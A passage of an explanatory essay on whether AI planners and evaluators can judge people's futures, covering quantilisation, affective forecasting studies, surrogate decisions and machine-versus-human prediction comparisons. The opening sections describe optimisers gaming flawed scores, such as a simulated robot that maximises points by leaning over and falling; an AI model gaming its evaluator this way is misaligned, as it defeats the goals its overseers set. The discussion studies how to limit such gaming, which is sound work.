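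The rule has a guarantee that holds whatever the evaluator gets wrong. Picking from the top 1% can make any option at most 100 times as likely as it was among ordinary options. The expected amount of any hidden harm can therefore rise at most 100-fold, or 1/q in general. If people in Marta's position ruin their health one time in 10,000, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will lead her to do so at most one time in 100.

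In the heavy-tailed example, overrated futures make up 0.1% of all futures and 10% of the top-scoring 1%. A quantiliser picks an overrated future one time in ten and a really good one otherwise, so its picks are worth about 2.4 on average. The planner that takes the best of 10,000 gets 0.0 from the same machine, and the person gets 1.7. The machine's better judgement is therefore useful again, as long as nobody searches too hard with it. This is because, as *Another view of quantilizers* explains, the rule relies only on the evaluator being accurate on average over ordinary options, and assumes the worst about where its errors fall. A test on ordinary pairs can measure roughly that average accuracy.

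*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) finds that quantilization has the best available guarantee when the evaluator may badly overrate options but can't underrate them by more than a fixed amount. If the evaluator may badly underrate options and only its overrating is limited, either plain maximising or copying ordinary behaviour has a better guarantee. If both kinds of error can be unlimited, only copying has a guarantee.

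Carey also tried quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot got points for leaning forward, and the system that maximised the score leaned over and fell. The quantilisers achieved more of the real goal than the maximisers in all three tasks. The strictest quantiliser also did much better than imitating the human demonstrations in the robot task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee, so the theory wasn't a very good predictor of where the method would work.

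The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. If a harm requires two particular steps in a row and the planner picks each step from the top 1% of options for that step, the harm can become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely. Ranking whole two-step plans would keep the factor at 100, but a year of Marta's life contains many steps.

A quantiliser stays close to what is typical, like the sampling planner that Grace's critics complained about. It limits how much likelier any option can become, whether excellent or terrible. If only one person in a million would think of the plan that suits Marta best, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks that plan at most once in 10,000 times. MIRI accepts that the method reduces the benefits of very capable AI along with the risks. A KL penalty, or a rule that marks down unfamiliar futures, involves the same trade-off.

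How much a planner loses by being cautious depends on where the gains are. If most people could live much better by doing what many others already do, a cautious planner with an accurate evaluator could find nearly all of the improvement. If the large gains are in futures unlike anything people have tried, developers would have to let the planner search where nobody has checked the evaluator. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that a fully general, autonomous system may be in the hardest case, where actions can turn out vastly better or worse than their scores. Copying people is then the only strategy with a guarantee, and a planner that copies people doesn't use the evaluator, even if it judges better than people do.

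## Psychology: how well people judge futures for themselves and for others

A planner that copies people to stay safe can only do as well as their judgement allows. Psychologists have measured part of that judgement by studying affective forecasting, which means predicting how one will feel after a future event. A learned evaluator that aims at well-being would have to beat these forecasts.

### Forecasts and feelings

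The basic method is to ask people how they expect to feel after an event, wait for it to happen, and then ask how they do feel. *Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000) summarises a well-known study of the 1994 election for governor of Texas. Researchers asked 57 voters leaving a polling station to rate their general happiness from 1 to 7 and to predict what it would be a month later if their candidate won or lost. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost to George W. Bush, averaged 5.0 before the result and predicted 4.1 if she lost. A month later they averaged 5.3.

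The researchers reached only 25 of the voters the second time, so the averages are rough. Other early studies had similar weaknesses. In one, young academics expected a decision about a permanent post to affect their happiness for years, but former colleagues who had got the post were not significantly happier than those who hadn't. Only seven people in that comparison had been denied a post in the previous five years.

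People seem to be worse at forecasting their reactions to bad events than to good ones. Students predicted that their happiness two months after a breakup would be 3.9 out of 7, while students who had recently been through one averaged 5.4. Single students forecast the effect of a new relationship almost exactly.

Wilson and colleagues give two explanations for why people overestimate how long events will affect their feelings. The first, immune neglect, is that people don't foresee how well they will explain bad news away. This can't explain why people sometimes overestimate how long good news will please them, so the second explanation is focalism. People imagine an event in isolation and forget the deadlines, dinners and car trouble that will soon take up their attention.

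They tested the second explanation on 88 students who followed college football. About half first filled in a diary for a day soon after an upcoming game, estimating how many hours they would spend in class, eating and with friends. These students predicted a smaller effect on their happiness in the three days after the game than the other students did.

### A dispute about the question

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) suspected in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the questionnaires caused part of the error. Suppose a researcher asks a voter to imagine that her candidate has lost, then asks how happy she will be "in general". She may take this to mean how she will feel when she remembers the loss. After the election, the researcher asks about her general happiness without mentioning the election, so her forecast looks exaggerated.

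They tested this on 394 students before and after the 2008 US presidential election. Students who later rated their general happiness had overestimated their reactions, especially if they had supported John McCain. Among students who instead rated their happiness about Barack Obama's victory, McCain's supporters had predicted their reactions about right, and Obama's had slightly underestimated theirs. In a separate survey, at least three-quarters of the students who got the general question said they had taken it to be about the election.

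Another of their experiments used exam grades. Most students got a lower grade than they expected. Those of them who were asked the usual question had predicted a general happiness of 4.4 on a nine-point scale and later reported 6.4. Other students first answered separate questions about how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. Those who then did worse than expected had predicted 5.4 and later reported 6.0. Clarifying the question removed about two-thirds of the error.

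Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies. When researchers asked about general feelings after a delay, people had overestimated their feelings by 0.80 standard deviations on average. When researchers asked about feelings toward the event itself, the average overestimate was 0.37 after a delay and about zero immediately after the event.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that this analysis had left out contrary studies, misclassified others and included experiments designed to reduce the bias. According to Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, these corrections raised the 0.37 to 0.53 and the zero to as much as 0.50. The error for delayed general questions was still significantly larger than the corrected error for immediate questions about the event.

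The dispute was partly about what counts as a delay. For their rejoinder, Levine and colleagues asked people to read a summary of an article about a child's death and predict how bad they would feel after reading all of it. The average forecast was 4.9 out of 9. People who read the article and rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.3. Those who first answered two questions about the writing averaged 3.4, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.9. Waiting even two minutes to measure feelings can therefore make a fairly accurate forecast look inaccurate.

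Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness. They disagree about whether people also overestimate how strongly they will feel while thinking about the event. The first error matters more for an evaluator that is meant to judge how Marta's whole year will feel.

A later paper, *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, argues that it is too simple to say people generally mispredict how intense their feelings will be, because studies have found overestimates, underestimates and accurate forecasts. But overestimates also appear outside the laboratory. In *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2020) compared people's forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years with what they later reported. People who moved into a home they had bought became more satisfied, but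 by less than they had expected. Both the forecasts and the later reports were of overall life satisfaction, so the objection about mismatched questions doesn't obviously apply.

### Wrong by how much, or in the wrong order?

The home buyers correctly predicted that buying would make them more satisfied, but misjudged how much. *Be optimistic or be cautious?* reports the same pattern in an experiment where people made offers that others accepted or rejected. People whose offers were accepted had predicted positive feelings of 6.9 and reported 6.3. Those whose offers were rejected had predicted negative feelings of 6.0 and reported 5.5.

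If Marta doubles the effect of every future on her happiness, she still ranks all three correctly. Focalism can change the ranking because it exaggerates some features more than others. Suppose the new job's salary and title would add 0.5 to her happiness and seeing less of her friends would subtract 0.8, so moving would leave her worse off by 0.3. If she triples the effect of the salary and title because they are what she pictures, and judges the rest correctly, she expects moving to raise her happiness by 0.7.

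Exaggerating only bad outcomes can also lead to bad decisions when the result is uncertain. Suppose a move has a 60% chance of raising Marta's happiness by 1 and a 40% chance of lowering it by 1. On average, the move would raise her happiness by 0.2. If she expects the bad result to lower her happiness by 3, she values the move at −0.6 and decides not to move, even though she has ranked the two results correctly.

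Another way to measure the accuracy of forecasts is to check whether people who predict more happiness than others end up happier than others. Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed earlier studies this way, and Gosling concluded that people are "not as hopeless" as the literature suggests, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*. Levine and colleagues report that the reanalysis found an average correlation of 0.28 between predicted and actual feelings, over 16 studies. If forecasts and feelings follow a joint normal distribution, the person who predicted more happiness in a random pair is actually happier about 59% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

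In the 2008 election study, the correlation was 0.89 when both questions could be about the election. But that figure combines the two candidates' supporters, so much of it probably comes from Obama's supporters expecting to be pleased and McCain's expecting to be upset. In the exam study, students' average forecast of how they would feel about a disappointing grade nearly matched how they felt on average, at 4.3 against 4.0. But across all the students who answered that question, forecasts and feelings correlated at only 0.31. Levine and colleagues point out that "lower than expected" covered everything from a slightly worse grade to a fail, and students hadn't made a separate forecast for each.

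None of these correlations measures how well Marta would rank her own futures, because they compare different people and she has to compare different lives for one person. Each voter, for example, lived through only one election result. People can rank the easy pairs. As Wilson and colleagues put it, most of us would know to ask a genie for good health and true love rather than severe arthritis and a bad marriage. It is much less clear how well people rank pairs close enough to make them hesitate, which are the pairs they would want an evaluator for.

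### Asking a stranger

People can predict how they will feel about an event more accurately by asking someone who has been through it than by imagining it. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested this with five-minute speed dates. Some women used information about a date to predict how much they would enjoy it. Others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed hers, and their predictions were more accurate. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which students predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by their peers.

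The size of the advantage is uncertain because the speed-date experiment had 25 predictions and the other experiment had 88. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* puts the advantage at 30 to 60% and illustrates it with an eight-day cruise, which the experiments didn't test.

The average of many strangers' reports should predict a person's enjoyment better than one stranger's report does. Suppose each person's enjoyment of an event is the sum of a shared part and a personal part that varies between people with variance v. If Marta uses one stranger's report as her forecast, her error is the difference between her personal part and the stranger's, so the average squared error is 2v. If she averages many strangers' reports, their personal parts nearly cancel and the average squared error falls to about v.

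Suppose Marta's own imagination has a squared error of 2.5. If v is 1, a single stranger does better, with a squared error of 2. If v is 2, a single stranger does worse, with a squared error of 4, but the average of many strangers still does better than Marta, with 2. This is a reason to expect a learned evaluator to help, because it can draw on thousands of reports and give more weight to people who resemble Marta. But it can't reduce the squared error below v unless it also learns how Marta differs from those people.

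Speed dates suit this method unusually well because the women were students at the same university and the event lasted five minutes. Somebody else's first year in a new city is much weaker evidence about Marta's, since most people who accept such a promotion don't have a sick father at home. They were also probably keener on the promotion than the people who refused it, so a model trained on their reports would overestimate how much the people who refused would have enjoyed it.

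Most people underestimate how much a stranger's report helps. Both the participants and a separate group of judges expected information about the event to give better predictions than the report would. People may therefore distrust a more accurate evaluator because it relies on other people's experience, so asking users which evaluator they trust would be a poor way to choose one.

### Deciding for a patient

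When patients are too ill to make decisions, doctors often ask a surrogate, who may be a relative or someone the patient has named, what the patient would have wanted. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed studies that asked patients what they would want in hypothetical medical situations and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Across 16 studies, surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time, according to Pallimed's *Accuracy of surrogate decision making; Physicians' willingness to limit life-sustaining care* (2006). Accuracy ranged from about 58% to 70% depending on the situation. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than those whom the law would have appointed.

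Next of kin are often spouses or adult children who have known the patient for decades, so it is surprising that they don't do better. This suggests that knowing a person well isn't enough to predict reliably what she would choose in a situation neither of you has faced. The women on the speed dates had the opposite advantage, a report of the event from a stranger.

Part of the shortfall arises because patients' own answers are inconsistent. If patients were as consistent as the people in the life-story survey, surrogates who matched 68% of their answers would identify the patient's settled preference about 76% of the time. Some bioethicists think the answers are so unstable that no predictor based on surveys could be shown to do much better than relatives. But for 68% to be the highest match any predictor could reach, patients would have to repeat their answers only about 56% of the time,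 barely better than chance.

Some patients also have no settled preference to predict. When Danis and colleagues gave patients a "don't know" option in a large 1994 study, 12% chose it for every question, and the researchers removed them from the analysis. In studies without that option, such patients have to pick an answer, and a surrogate who doesn't guess it is counted as wrong. This is one reason to compare relatives with a statistical model on the same patients before calling either a poor predictor.

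These studies also test whether surrogates can predict a patient's stated choice, not her well-being. A healthy patient who refuses treatment because she thinks life with a disability would be unbearable is making an affective forecast, and people tend to overestimate how long bad events will make them unhappy. A surrogate who correctly predicts her refusal will repeat any mistake behind it. Some people will think a surrogate should do this anyway, out of respect for her wishes. But the 68% figure measures how well relatives know what patients would choose, and is only weak evidence of how well they judge what would be good for them.

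### How repeatable are reports of well-being?

Reports of well-being are noisy too. In 2005, Alan Krueger and David Schkade interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart. Their two ratings of life satisfaction correlated at 0.59, and their two scores on a diary-based measure of feelings correlated at 0.64.

The maximum correlation between a prediction and one of these life-satisfaction ratings is therefore about 0.77, the square root of 0.59. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, someone who knew two people's true satisfaction exactly could tell which of them gave the higher rating about 78% of the time. Someone who used their ratings from two weeks earlier would be right 70% of the time.

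Some of the change over two weeks was presumably real. A woman who got good news between the interviews may have answered accurately both times. In that case 0.59 understates the reliability of each answer, and the ceiling for predicting how she feels on the day is higher. The higher ceiling doesn't help anyone predict her answer a year ahead, because nobody could have known about the news.

Developers can raise the ceiling by averaging repeated ratings. If the errors are independent, the average of five ratings has a reliability of 0.88, which allows a correlation of up to 0.94. Calling Marta every evening for a month would give a much better target than calling her once, but it wouldn't remove errors she makes every evening, such as never admitting to a stranger that she is lonely.

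These figures leave plenty of room for a better forecaster. If the reports in the affective forecasting studies were about as reliable as Krueger and Schkade's, noise would have limited the correlation between forecasts and reports to 0.77, and people achieved 0.28. But a machine couldn't close all of that gap, because no one can foresee some of what makes people happy or unhappy.

### What later reports can't settle

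A person's later report of how they felt is a reasonable check on a forecast of their feelings if the experience is short and the person changes little. For example, a woman who says she disliked a speed date is almost certainly right. Outcomes that take years are harder to check this way, partly because people adapt to events that still matter to them.

Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months after the attacks, their everyday feelings were no different from before, but when asked about the attacks themselves, they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger. In their reply to Wilson and Gilbert, Levine and colleagues give the example of parents whose child died years ago. The parents' everyday mood may have largely recovered, but telling them so wouldn't persuade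 them to let their other children play in traffic. If developers tested an evaluator only against average mood, it could score such a death as a minor event and still pass.

People can also change what they mean by a number. A new parent may feel greater joy and worse distress than she had thought possible, and start reserving 10 out of 10 for something better than she used to. If she answers 7 both before and after the birth, her happiness may still have changed. Asking her to rate both periods afterwards keeps the scale the same, but her rating of the earlier period then depends on her memory of it.

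The outcome can also change what people want. Before the election, the Texas voters who supported Richards rated Bush's likely performance as governor at 2.9 out of 7, and expected to feel the same a month later if he won. A month after his win, they rated it at 3.6, although he hadn't yet taken office.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child, change people so much that they can't imagine beforehand what life afterwards would be like for them. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* disputes this by comparing how accurately people forecast their feelings about transformative and ordinary experiences. This comparison is a good test of whether people can predict how they will feel, but it can't show whether their preferences from before or after the experience should count.

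Suppose that if Marta takes the promotion, she comes to love the work and would rate it 8 and a year with her father 5. If she looks after her father instead, she comes to care much less about her career and would rate that year 8 and the promotion 4. Even if both forecasts were perfectly accurate and both reports honest, each future Marta would say she had made the right choice. More reports from either of them wouldn't settle which future is better, so developers would have to decide whether to use Marta's current ranking or that of one of her possible future selves.

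## Comparisons: machines and people predicting the same person's choices

If developers settle on Marta's present ranking as the target, researchers can study it easily, because they can ask people to choose today and immediately check who predicted their choices correctly. Several teams have compared machines with people on tasks like this, and the results depend heavily on which people the machine was compared with.

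### Two lives on a screen

The life-story survey by Abdel Haq and colleagues comes closest to Marta's case. A research assistant wrote 28 short biographies covering work, family, hobbies and death. The researchers then randomly varied the main character's age at death from 60 to 90, income by up to a third above or below what is typical for the job, and whether the character struggled at work. In one sample pair, Ryan, a married pastor with a household income of $124,000, tries to adopt a child but fails, and dies of cancer at 79. Mia plays in a band with her brothers, earns $83,000, never marries and dies of meningitis at 73.

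The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to match the adult population on age, gender, race, education and income. The typical respondent spent about two minutes on each pair. The researchers told GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American and asked it the same question, sometimes letting it reason before it answered. Like the respondents, the model wasn't asked to predict anyone's choices. It couldn't have memorised the human results, because nobody had published them yet.

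The table shows how often various predictors match one person's choice. Most of these results were reported as correlations. Since each story was about equally likely to win, a correlation of r means that (1 + r)/2 of the choices match.

| Predictor | Matches the person's choice |
|---|---|
| Another respondent's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering at once | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
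| The majority's preference (estimated) | 71% |
| The same person's choice four weeks earlier | 74% |
| The person's settled preference (estimated) | 85% |

GPT-5.4 probably predicts better than another respondent does, since its lead is about 2.5 standard errors without reasoning and 3 with it. However, another respondent is a surprisingly weak baseline.

### Naming the favourite

Suppose 70% of people prefer Ryan's life to Mia's. A rule that always names Ryan's life is right about 70% of them. A randomly chosen respondent has a 70% chance of preferring Ryan's life, which matches 70% of people, and a 30% chance of preferring Mia's, which matches the other 30%:

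0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

The rule therefore beats the random respondent by 12 percentage points without using any information about the individual. It does better on every pair where opinion is uneven but not unanimous, because a respondent who prefers the less popular option in effect predicts that everyone prefers it.

GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than this rule would have done. The researchers couldn't simply count the majority for each pair, because they had made 21,270 different pairs and averaged fewer than two choices on each. They estimated it in steps:

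1. The 74% repeat rate is a correlation of 0.49. If people choose from a fixed preference some of the time and at random otherwise, the random share is 1 − √0.49, or 30%.
2. Two different people agree less often than one person agrees with herself. The difference implies that in an average pair 80% of people really prefer the more popular life, which noise in their answers reduces to 71%.
3. GPT-5.4 repeats its own choices much more reliably. When it reasons first, its random share is only 6%.
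4. The correlation between the model's choices and a person's is then a product of four numbers, 0.70 × 0.94 × 0.59 × accuracy = 0.356. The first two are the non-random shares for the person and the model, and 0.59 is the majority's average lead over the minority.

Solving for the accuracy gives an estimated 92% chance that GPT-5.4 correctly infers what the majority prefers, or 86% without reasoning. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true figure could be 100%. The true figure could also be lower than estimated, because the calculation assumes that GPT-5.4 is as likely to misjudge a lopsided pair as a close one. If it mostly misjudges close pairs, which seems more likely, each mistake lowers the correlation less, so GPT-5.4 must make more mistakes to produce the same correlation.

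Under the same statistical model, a majority vote of five other respondents would predict a person's choice about as well as GPT-5.4 does without reasoning, and a vote of nine about as well as it does with reasoning. This makes GPT-5.4 useful for predicting what Americans would think of a pair of lives that none of them has read about.

It also means that better models can gain little more by predicting what most people prefer. A successor that knew the majority's preference in every pair would score 71%, three points more than GPT-5.4. A predictor could score higher only by knowing how Marta differs from most people.

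The researchers tried to provide that knowledge by giving GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, along with answers to eight questions about attitudes, such as how important it is to live a long life. The correlation with the person's choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered without reasoning, and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it used reasoning. The extra facts changed the model's choices but didn't bring them noticeably closer to the respondent's. The attitudes may still help predict choices, since GPT-5.4 had no examples of how the two are related.

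A fairer comparison would be with people who are trying to guess what most people prefer. Even someone who would much rather be Mia may know that most people would rather be Ryan. The study didn't ask anyone to make that guess, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 is better at it than people are.

### Good predictions, wrong prices

Abdel Haq and colleagues also estimated how much income people would give up for a longer life. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4's valuation of longevity relative to income was 44% higher than people's, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the two were equal. With reasoning, the model predicted choices better, but its valuation of longevity was further from people's, at 126% higher, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

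Overvaluing longevity could lead a planner to give bad advice. In the survey, the story with the longer life often had other advantages too, so this error seldom changed the result. A planner that can vary income and years separately would search for futures that trade one for the other, and it would keep giving up more income for extra years than people would want. A developer who chose the evaluator with the higher pairwise accuracy would choose the version that makes this error.

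People may undervalue long lives, and the model may be closer to what they would endorse on reflection. The researchers say they can't yet tell whether language models recover people's preferences or copy biases that look like preferences. They suggest testing models on decisions where the best choice is known and people often get it wrong.

The order in which the two stories appeared also biased GPT-5.4. Without reasoning, its choices were affected about five times as strongly as people's, and in the opposite direction. A developer can cancel out this bias by asking twice, with the order reversed the second time. The longevity error is harder to notice because someone has to measure people's own trade-off first.

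### Friends, spouses and jokes

Friends and spouses should be harder to beat than strangers, because they know the person. Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) compared people with a recommender system at predicting which jokes someone would find funny, in *Making sense of recommendations*. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described one of their experiments in the Valley News (2016). In 61 pairs of visitors to a Chicago museum, most of them friends or relatives, each person rated 12 jokes, then saw four of their partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. The recommender also worked from four ratings, but it had learned from 454 people's data how ratings of any four jokes relate to ratings of the rest.

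The recommender scored 61% and people scored 57%, according to *It's No Joke*, a blog post that quotes an article in Forbes. The recommender beat even close friends and spouses. The post covers 75 pairs, and 71% of the participants had known each other for more than five years.

Both scores are low, but how low is hard to judge without knowing how consistently people rate the same joke twice. The recommender's four-point lead also may not come from understanding anybody's sense of humour. It had hundreds of people's ratings of each joke, while a husband had only his own reaction and four of his wife's ratings. Guessing that she will prefer the joke most people find funnier is the majority rule again. A follow-up study could show the husband the average ratings and test whether he then predicts as well as the recommender.

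Sunstein found the result startling because humour seems so subjective, and he expected algorithms to help in many other areas. That expectation is reasonable where many people rate the same items, as hundreds can with the 12 jokes, but only Marta has her three futures to rate.

People were reluctant to rely on the recommender even so, partly because they thought a person's way of recommending jokes was easier to understand.

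### Facebook Likes

The best-known comparison is of personality judgements, which aren't predictions of choices, though personality affects many choices. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, studied 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer model predicted the volunteers' scores from their Facebook Likes, the pages and other items they had publicly endorsed. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the scores, compared with 0.49 for judgements by the volunteers' Facebook friends. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the model would correctly identify which of two people scored higher on a trait about 69% of the time, compared with about 66% for a friend.

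The model did better when it had more Likes. The University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection* reports that the model needed 10 Likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227, so their spouse was still slightly ahead of the model.

The friends used a 10-item version of the questionnaire, which records an opinion more coarsely than 100 items would. That may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, since the friends did about as well as friends and relatives had done in decades of earlier research.

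A bigger issue is that the study used each person's description of herself as the right answer. If Marta thinks she is well organised and her sister knows she isn't, the sister's accurate judgment lowers her score. The model has learned how people with certain Likes fill in the questionnaire, so it can gain points by predicting the flattering answer.

The model's judgements predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' judgements did, and for some outcomes better than the person's own ratings. This partial check suggests that the model had learned more than self-flattery. But liking a political party's page is practically a statement of political attitude, so for that outcome the model's input nearly contained the answer.

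### Patients who can't say

Relatives predict a patient's treatment wishes correctly only about two times in three, which seems to leave plenty of room for a machine to do better. The simplest machine is the majority rule, which predicts that each patient will give the answer most patients give, called the modal preference. In 2000, William Smucker and colleagues found that this rule predicted elderly patients' choices about life-sustaining treatment as well as the people those patients had chosen to decide for them (*Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Choices as Well as Patients' Chosen Surrogates Do*).

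The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a *patient preference predictor* to improve on the rule by using facts such as a patient's age and sex. In 2024, Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed training a language model on the patient's own writing and past decisions. They argued that this was feasible and desirable, but they didn't test the model's accuracy on patients.

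Two methods with the same average accuracy can fail very different patients. Suppose 75% of men in the father's condition would refuse a ventilator. The majority rule is right about all of them and wrong about the 25% who want one. Relatives who are right 75% of the time in both groups have the same average accuracy. If Marta's father is among the 25%, he should want Marta to decide, because relatives are right about 75% of those patients and the majority rule is right about none.

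### Interviews and digital twins

A language model can learn a great deal about a person from an interview. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans at length, gave a language model each transcript and had it answer survey questions as that person would. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), these agents reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own two weeks later. People repeated 79.5% of their answers, so the agents' raw accuracy was roughly 68%, and they predicted participants' answers less accurately than the participants' own earlier answers did.

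Part of the 85% comes from answers that most people share. If 90% of people answer yes to a question, an agent that says yes for everyone is right 90% of the time but can't identify anyone who says no. In the first version of the study, agents that knew only a person's demographic details scored roughly 70% on the same relative measure. The interviews therefore helped considerably, but agents could get most of the score without them.

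A correlation across people removes what their answers have in common, and the results look much weaker on that measure. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies comparing Americans with their *digital twins*, language models that answer as particular people, built from each person's extensive answers to earlier surveys. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only about 0.2. At that level, a twin-based prediction of which of two people will give the higher answer is right about 56% of the time. The detailed personal data improved predictions of how people differed from one another but hardly improved predictions of their exact answers.

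The 85% and the 0.2 are compatible, because an agent can get most answers right and still be nearly useless at telling people apart. Anyone reporting a figure like the 85% should therefore also report how often the most common answer to each question would have been right. *S²-MAS* (2026), which describes a large simulation of a society, includes a control of this kind to measure how much predictions improve with information about the respondent.

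Some developers want the model's answers to vary as much as people's do. The twins' answers varied less than people's, and *Conditional Endorsement* cites similar findings for synthetic survey responses in general. One remedy is to train the model further (fine-tune it) on people's actual answers. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that SOCRATES, a model fine-tuned on individual responses to experiments, matched the spread of answers in new studies 26% better than the model it started from.

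Matching the spread of people's answers is the right aim for a simulated opinion poll but not for predicting Marta's choice. If 70% of people prefer Ryan's life, a model that picks it at random 70% of the time matches the spread perfectly. But it predicts an individual's choice correctly 58% of the time, the same as using a random stranger's answer. Always picking Ryan's life would be correct 70% of the time.

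### Centaur

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a model designed to predict human choices in general, in *Nature*. They fine-tuned Llama, an open language model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It kept an advantage when the researchers changed a task's cover story. The study compared Centaur only with other models, so it doesn't show that Centaur predicts people's choices better than people do.

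Centaur is also given the choices a participant has already made in the same experiment. Somebody who has pressed the left button nine times is likely to press it again, and a predictor can be fairly accurate by using such habits. They are information about the individual, but Marta has never chosen between a promotion and a sick father, so she has no earlier choices of that kind to predict from.

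Critics doubted that Centaur had understood the tasks. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task instructions with an instruction to always give one particular answer. A person would obey, but in some tasks Centaur kept predicting the answers people had given under the original instructions. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall far longer strings of digits than people can, which is strange for a model of human memory.

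The digits matter mainly to psychologists who want to use Centaur as a theory of the mind. Ignoring the instructions is a more serious failure for an evaluator, because a planner will propose situations that differ from the training data in some decisive detail. A predictor that has learned what people usually do in similar-looking situations may miss that detail.

### Attraction between two particular people

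In 2017, Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel tried to predict which speed-daters would want each other, but they failed completely on the most important part. Single people completed more than 100 measures of their traits and partner preferences, then went on a series of four-minute dates. The researchers used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

The study divided romantic desire into three parts. Suppose the average rating at an event is 5 out of 10, and Marta gives Tom an 8. She rates everyone about 1 point higher than other women do, and the women Tom meets rate him about 1 point higher than they rate other men. That leaves 1 point specific to Marta and Tom. The models predicted 4 to 18% of the variation in how keen people were on others in general and 7 to 27% of the variation in how desirable others found them, but none of the variation specific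 to a pair.

No human judge attempted the task, so a matchmaker might have failed just as badly. The models had only questionnaires completed before the couples met, and data on a few hundred people may be too little to find subtle combinations of traits. A current language model that had read Marta's and Tom's messages could well do better. In Gilbert's speed-dating experiment, a report from another woman improved predictions, but it is easier to learn about Tom's general appeal from such a report than about his appeal to Marta.

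The result fits the findings of the life-story survey, where GPT-5.4 could identify which life was popular but couldn't use a respondent's attitudes to predict who would disagree. Whether a city suits Marta depends partly on the city itself, which other people's experience can help her judge. The rest is specific to the combination of her and the city, and may be what she most wants to know.

### The broken leg

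A statistical formula may predict very well whether people will go to the cinema next week, but anyone who knows that a person has broken her leg will predict her choice better than the formula. Iakovlev and Liang (2024) open *The Value of Context* with this example, which they take from the surgeon Atul Gawande, and then work out how much such knowledge should be worth.

In Iakovlev and Liang's model, each person has a long list of yes-or-no facts, and an unknown function turns the list into the quantity to be judged, such as how ill she is. A machine judge and a human judge both see some standard facts. The machine also sees a large share of the remaining facts, the same ones for everybody. The human judge sees a smaller share, but these facts can vary from person to person, because each person can explain her circumstances. The model assumes the best possible conversation, which brings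 out the facts that help the person most. The *value of context* is how much better off she is with this human judge than with one who sees only the standard facts.

They prove that the expected value of context shrinks to zero as the list grows, assuming that the person doesn't know beforehand which of the extra facts matter or in which direction, and that a longer list doesn't make the outcome more predictable overall. Intuitively, when every fact can change the meaning of every other, even a well-chosen handful reveals very little.

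A person who wants an accurate judgement should prefer the machine once the list of extra facts is long enough. If the human judge has 10% of those facts and the machine has 90%, 14 facts can be enough, given mild conditions on what the person wants. But someone who mainly fears an extreme verdict, as a loan applicant who would be badly hurt by a very low rating might, should prefer the human judge, because a judge who knows less gives verdicts closer to the average.

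The result can fail when only a few facts matter and the person can reveal all of them, or when she knows which facts matter. Both conditions hold for the broken leg and for the illness of Marta's father. The theorem is therefore consistent with the example, but it implies that such cases have to be common before a human judge's flexibility outweighs the machine's extra information.

Suppose a machine is right about 80% of ordinary choices, but only 20% of choices where its data lacks a decisive fact. Marta's sister is right about 70% of ordinary choices and always right when there is a decisive fact, because she knows it. If such facts matter in 5% of choices, the machine is right 77% of the time overall and the sister 71.5%. If they matter in 20%, the machine is right 68% of the time and the sister 76%. The two are equally accurate when such facts matter in about 11% of choices, and above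 that the sister is more accurate. The share is probably well below 11% for choices of lunch and well above it for choices like Marta's.

Language models don't fit the theorem's description of a machine well, because they don't have a fixed list of inputs. Marta can tell the model that her father is ill. Her sister's remaining advantage is knowing facts that Marta doesn't think to mention or hasn't noticed about herself. But a model with the right facts may still fail to use them, as GPT-5.4 did with the attitude questions. Iakovlev and Liang exclude this problem by assuming that both judges draw the correct conclusions from whatever they see.

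### Leads, ties and losses

| What the machine predicted | Rival | Machine | Rival's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two lives | Another respondent | 66–68% | 61% | Machine leads |
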